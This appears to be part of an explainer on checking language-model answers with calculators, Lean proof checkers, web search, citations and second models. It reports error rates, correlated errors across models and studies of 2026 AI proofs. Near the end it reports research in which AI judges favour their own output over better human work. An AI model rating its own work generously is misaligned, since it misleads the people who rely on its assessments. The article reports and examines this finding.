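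These interruptions still did more good than harm, whereas Theron's inserted doubt often ruined correct solutions. Unlike a low confidence figure, two unequal numbers give a model new evidence and show it exactly which line to redo.

Like the calculator, the check can't detect when an equation is the wrong one for the problem. The equation 37 × 144 − 5 = 5,323 is true, so it would pass, even though it gives the school the wrong number of pencils. Elimelech and colleagues say that misread questions, poor strategies and correct calculations from false premises can all pass.

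### How a proof checker works

A proof checker tests a whole argument instead of separate equations. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved.

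The statement 2 + 2 = 4 shows the idea. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number, which we can write as S, so 3 is S(2) and 4 is S(S(2)). Two rules define addition:

$$n+0=n\qquad\text{and}\qquad n+S(m)=S(n+m)$$

Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once gives

$$2+2=S(2+1)=S(S(2+0))=S(S(2))=4$$

The kernel can confirm each of these steps mechanically. No sequence of such steps leads to 2 + 2 = 5, however persuasively someone argues for it. A proof of a major theorem may need millions of steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

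This strictness makes an unreliable source of proofs useful. Suppose a model gets one proof right in every 1,000 attempts. A reviewer who passes every right proof and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about 10 wrong proofs for each right one, so an accepted proof has about a 9% chance of being right. If the checker never passes a wrong proof, every accepted proof is right, and the 999 failures use only computing time. A formal proof is also stricter than a set of unit tests, because a proof that the leap-year function meets its specification covers every year, including 1900, not just the years tested.

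### Two proofs from 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, and that the company had formalised many, but not all, of the proofs in Lean. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the release's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. Lean's kernel, which checks each step of a formalised proof, rejects a step that relies on a sign error.

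The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and that proof has a Lean certificate. A unique game is a puzzle with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that such a puzzle can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable. The conjecture implies that for a large class of optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard method is intractable.

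The written proof gave experts little reason for confidence. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper "horribly written", with citations that were often irrelevant, and needed an AI model to piece together one of its claims from scattered passages. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone. The theorem is proved all the same, because the kernel's check does not depend on clarity, apt references or the other signs that readers usually go by.

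The second case is the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators on Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. An operator moves the points of the space according to a linear rule. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator must map some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published an operator, found by an internal Claude model, that has no such subspace.

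*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) is an example of a careful outside check. The auditors rebuilt the formal proof separately and searched it for "sorry", the word that lets an author leave a gap in a Lean proof. They found none, and the proof used only three standard axioms. The proof then passed three checkers written in different programming languages, which the auditors used because a fault in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

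### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The auditors also had to check the statement of the theorem. Mathematicians had already found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not exist. If the formal statement had used Banach spaces instead of Hilbert spaces, the kernel would have accepted a valid proof of a known result. Go Check Yourself expanded every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces.

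It is easy to write a formal statement that doesn't match the informal one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone formalising it writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", the resulting statement has a one-line proof, since any even number *n* is 1 plus *n* − 1. Other mistakes are subtler. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else.

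According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release, or 13%, didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. As in the pencil problem, the program works correctly and the error is in the translation.

Checking a translation is still far less work than checking a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a smaller OpenAI release from August 2026, where checking the translation means reading 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. The saving grows with the length of the proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean long, but its theorem can be stated in a few lines.

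SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that mathematicians must also judge whether a result matters. A kernel can't check whether a result is new, either. Novaknown reports that of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers.

### Which questions have such a check

All these tools need a question stated in a form that determines which answers are correct. Questions about arithmetic, algebraic identities, chess moves and the validity of formal proofs can be stated this way. So can questions about code, to the extent that its tests or specification cover them. For these questions, the missing internal check matters much less, provided that someone translates the question correctly and the model uses the tool.

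Calculation and proof checking can't establish facts such as the village postmaster's birthday or whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. There is also no agreed formal rule for deciding whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is wise.

Outside tools can check only part of the answer to many practical questions. Suppose a model advises 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a patient who weighs 70 kilograms. A calculator can confirm that this comes to 1,050 milligrams, but someone has to look up whether 15 is the right figure.

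## Search, cited sources and other models as outside checks

Many chatbots can now search the web for a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, as they answer. Developers and users can also have a second model check an answer. Unlike a proof checker, both methods rely on a language model to interpret text, so the check can fail in some of the same ways as the original answer.

### How a chatbot answers with search

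Search-based answering has roughly five steps.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Form a query | The model turns the question into search terms | It searches for the wrong thing, or keeps a mistake from the question |
| Retrieve | A search engine returns pages or passages | The right page is missing, or the page it returns is old or false |
| Read | The text of the pages enters the model's context | The model takes the wrong figure from a table |
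| Write | The model predicts an answer from the question and the pages | It adds a detail that no page contains |
| Cite | The model attaches links to its sentences | The page exists but doesn't support the sentence |

If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed on only 86% of questions.

A search doesn't change the model's parameters. It adds the retrieved text to the context, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that fit that text. This can correct an error, but it can also cause one if the page is bad, much as two false sentences made Llama-3-8B less likely to answer the next question correctly.

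Some of these errors are easy to find. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* gives the example of a question with a mistaken name, which makes it difficult to answer correctly. The newsletter Popular Information describes a retrieval error by Microsoft's Copilot. When asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006.

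Citing a real page that doesn't support the claim is probably the hardest error to notice. Suppose a hospital's website gives 15 milligrams per kilogram as the adult dose of a drug, and a chatbot cites that page for a child's dose. The link works, the hospital is reputable, and the page contains both the drug's name and the number 15, so only someone who reads the passage will see the problem.

### Where search goes wrong

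Between 9 and 22 February 2026, researchers tested six commercial models with web search on questions drawn from BBC News reports in six languages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, or about 12%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was always among the options, and open questions would presumably have produced more errors.

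The researchers had three language models sort the wrong answers into eight categories. Two categories accounted for over 70% of the errors, and one of these was retrieval failure, where the model didn't find relevant enough material. Stanford HAI concludes that retrieval, rather than reasoning, causes most of the errors. The models that did the sorting may share blind spots, so the exact split is uncertain. A failed search also leads to a false answer only if the model guesses instead of admitting that it found nothing, and a multiple-choice test encourages guessing.

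Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five regional services. The gap remained when the researchers left out GPT-4o mini, the weakest model. The other five models were wrong about 16% of the time in Hindi and 5% to 8% elsewhere. Relevant Hindi pages may be harder to find, or the models may read Hindi less well, which even a perfect search engine would not fix.

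### Answers with and without search

Google's FACTS benchmark has separate parts for questions a model answers from memory and questions it answers with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores.

| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
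| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

With search, the gap between the best and worst of these models is about 11 points, compared with 46 when they answer from memory. We would expect this if search supplies facts that a model lacks. But the parts use different questions, so we can't tell from the table how much search improved any one model. The last column suggests that the reading step is also unreliable, since the models fell short on at least three tasks in ten even with the document in the prompt.

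Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* compares how well models label claims by how true they are when using memory alone, extra reasoning, web search, or evidence the researchers had selected. The researchers scored the labels with macro F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of claims given the label that deserve it with the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. Macro F1 is the average across all labels, and a perfect score is 1.

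The models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Reasoning added 0.06, which fits the earlier point that a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned. Web search helped some models more than others, and selected evidence helped most. Selecting the evidence removes the first two steps in the table above, so finding the right page is evidently much of the difficulty. However, if the selected evidence contains a professional's verdict on the same claim, the model can mostly copy it, and a user with a new claim has no such verdict to supply.

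A model that uses search can also repeat false claims from the pages it finds. In September 2025, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated news report with an AI-generated imitation of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in a Russian propaganda network.

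A later test had better results. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. The two tests used different questions, so they don't measure a trend. But they show that web access alone doesn't determine the result, since search engines and AI summaries also draw on the web.

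### Whether citations support the answer

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the largest reviews of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters took part. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the results for each assistant.

| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem of any kind | Answers with a sourcing problem |
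|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

A sourcing problem includes giving no source at all, so 72% is not the share of Gemini's answers with a false citation.

Citation quality was a poor guide to accuracy. The share of answers with sourcing problems ranged from 15% to 72% across the four assistants, but the share with major accuracy problems ranged only from 18% to 22%, according to Popular Information. Perplexity, which tied for the fewest sourcing problems, wrongly said that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law doesn't regulate it.

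Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, reports an audit by Just Facts, a politically engaged publisher, which put 100 questions to each of four chatbots. It counted 74 false answers out of 400 and 86 cases of invented sources. Just Facts designed the questions to bring out falsehoods popular on the political left or right, so the 18.5% error rate doesn't describe ordinary use. The invented sources probably came from the models' memory, because a system that copies a link from a page it has just retrieved has a real page to cite. Software can remove this kind of error by testing whether each link opens, but a reader still has to check that the page supports the sentence.

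### Answers that change from day to day

Over five months, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 about fake images and false claims then circulating online, both before and after it published articles on them. It found 39 major errors, a count that doesn't show how likely any one answer was to be wrong.

Full Fact used the models' programming interfaces, where search is usually off by default. Some models later corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's work, so at least those models could presumably reach recent pages. But a new rumour can fill the search results before anyone publishes a correction, and until then a model that searches may find only the false version.

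In October 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported a test of how stable chatbots' answers are. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, 2026) the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, they marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID. They judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

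Many of the answers Full Fact scored were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. In a handful of cases models were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Full Fact scored only the finished answers, so its results don't show whether an outdated figure came from old training text or from an old page that a search returned.

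A model that is right 99% of the time would have only about an even chance of answering a question correctly on each of 70 days, if the days were independent. Google DeepMind's test Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right every time. The leading model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Search can add to the variation because its results change from day to day.

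### Testing an answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful. A common method splits the answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and has a model label each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims, about her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes and their subject. A biography will support the first three and contradict the last, because her second prize was in chemistry. The developer can then correct that claim and keep the rest.

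The method needs an accurate checker. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, two of them false, and the checker catches 80% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. On average it will flag 1.6 false claims and 1.8 true ones, so slightly more than half of its flags will be wrong. It will catch both errors 64% of the time.

Checking an answer one claim at a time can also miss errors of omission. Each sentence about a welfare benefit may be correct for England and supported by a source, yet the whole answer may mislead a reader in Scotland. Full Fact's staff found omissions of this kind. Failing to find a claim online also doesn't show that it is false, because true claims about obscure subjects often don't appear there either.

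### When two models make the same mistake

A second model could judge each claim, or answer the same question so that someone can compare the answers. This helps less if the two models make mistakes on the same questions.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 questions, but if they miss the same questions, both will be wrong on 100.

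| Overlap between the models' errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Both right | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 180 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 50 | 100 | 850 | 5.6% |
| All errors shared | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

In the first row, the second model exposes 90 of the first model's 100 errors by disagreeing. In the last row, it exposes none, and its agreement gives the user no new information.

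Adding more models doesn't remove the errors they share. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is still wrong 10% of the time, but all models make the same mistake on 5% of the questions and the rest of their errors are independent, the vote of three is wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more such models can't bring that below 5%.

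The Grosu story is a real example of a shared error. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated the fabricated story as fact, so a majority vote among all ten would have accepted it as true.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a finer measure, because two models can both be wrong but disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) considers only cases where at least one model is wrong, since those are the cases where a second model could help. The share of them in which both models give the same wrong answer is

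$$J\times E$$

where *J* is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is, and *E* is the probability that their answers match, given that both are wrong. For the independent models above, *J* is 10/190, or about 5%. On a test with three equally tempting wrong options, *E* would be one third by chance, and the product would be under 2%.

### How often models share errors

Real models match more often than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM, where each question had three wrong options. It found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. In an extreme case, two Llama models built on related networks did so 97% of the time.

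Models' errors matched more when the models shared a developer or architecture or were similar in size. A checker from another company is therefore a better choice than a second copy of the same model. But these and the other measured features explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how much errors matched, so using another company's model doesn't guarantee different errors.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Perhaps they no longer make the varied mistakes of weaker models, and their remaining errors come from widespread misconceptions and trick questions. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because good models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

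*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each made when estimating the chances of events in 568 questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size and each pair has a correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

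$$\sqrt{\frac{1+2r}{3}}$$

This reduces the error by only 8% at a correlation of 0.77, compared with 32% at 0.2. But part of the correlation doesn't come from the models' faults. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both miss by the same amount. Human forecasters face such surprises too, so comparing the models with them is more informative than the 0.77 alone, if the questions were similar.

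There is less evidence on confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be confident, averaging about 0.85 and 0.78. But with only 12 questions that both got wrong, their agreement on wrong answers was not statistically significant, and faulty questions may explain some of it.

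Agreement between model families can be evidence that an answer is right. In the middle row of the table above, it raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 94%, though the increase would be much larger if the models were independent. The paper's statement that agreement "is itself not evidence of correctness" is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### Models that favour their own work

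A model used as a judge may also be too generous to its own answers. The research group Epoch AI saw signs of this when it tested models on its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

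*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November, after a second round with newer models, that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference could compare its own weak draft with a stronger one and still keep its own.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that models can recognise their own text and tend to rate it more highly. A reader's comment on the paper suggests a simpler cause, that a model judges an answer by in effect answering the question again and comparing the results. A model that has wrongly learned that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon would approve its own answer and reject a correct one from another model, even if it couldn't tell which one it wrote.

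Shared errors can't be the whole explanation, though. In the "ownership bias" experiment described earlier, models became more confident in the same answer when researchers labelled it as the models' own.

PulseAugur's *Study finds no self-preference bias in LLM text revision* summarises contrary evidence from a test of four model families on instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Each model had broken an instruction, and the program had confirmed that a proposed edit would fix it. In 85 comparisons, models rejected valid edits about as often when they had written the text as when they acted as neutral judges. The sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. The results may also differ from Epoch's because taste matters little in judging whether a text meets a word limit and much more in judging the quality of a research article.

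### Fresh evidence and repeated opinions

Search can supply facts that a model never learned, such as a village postmaster's birthday. Suppose a search finds a parish register entry under his name. If there is a 95% chance that the entry is about the right man, and the model reads the date correctly 98% of the time, its answer has about a 93% chance of being right.

A second model that reads the same entry may catch a misread date. It will probably miss that the entry is for another man with the postmaster's name, because nothing on the page shows this. A census return that gives the postmaster's age could expose the error, if a model searches for one and detects that the two records conflict.
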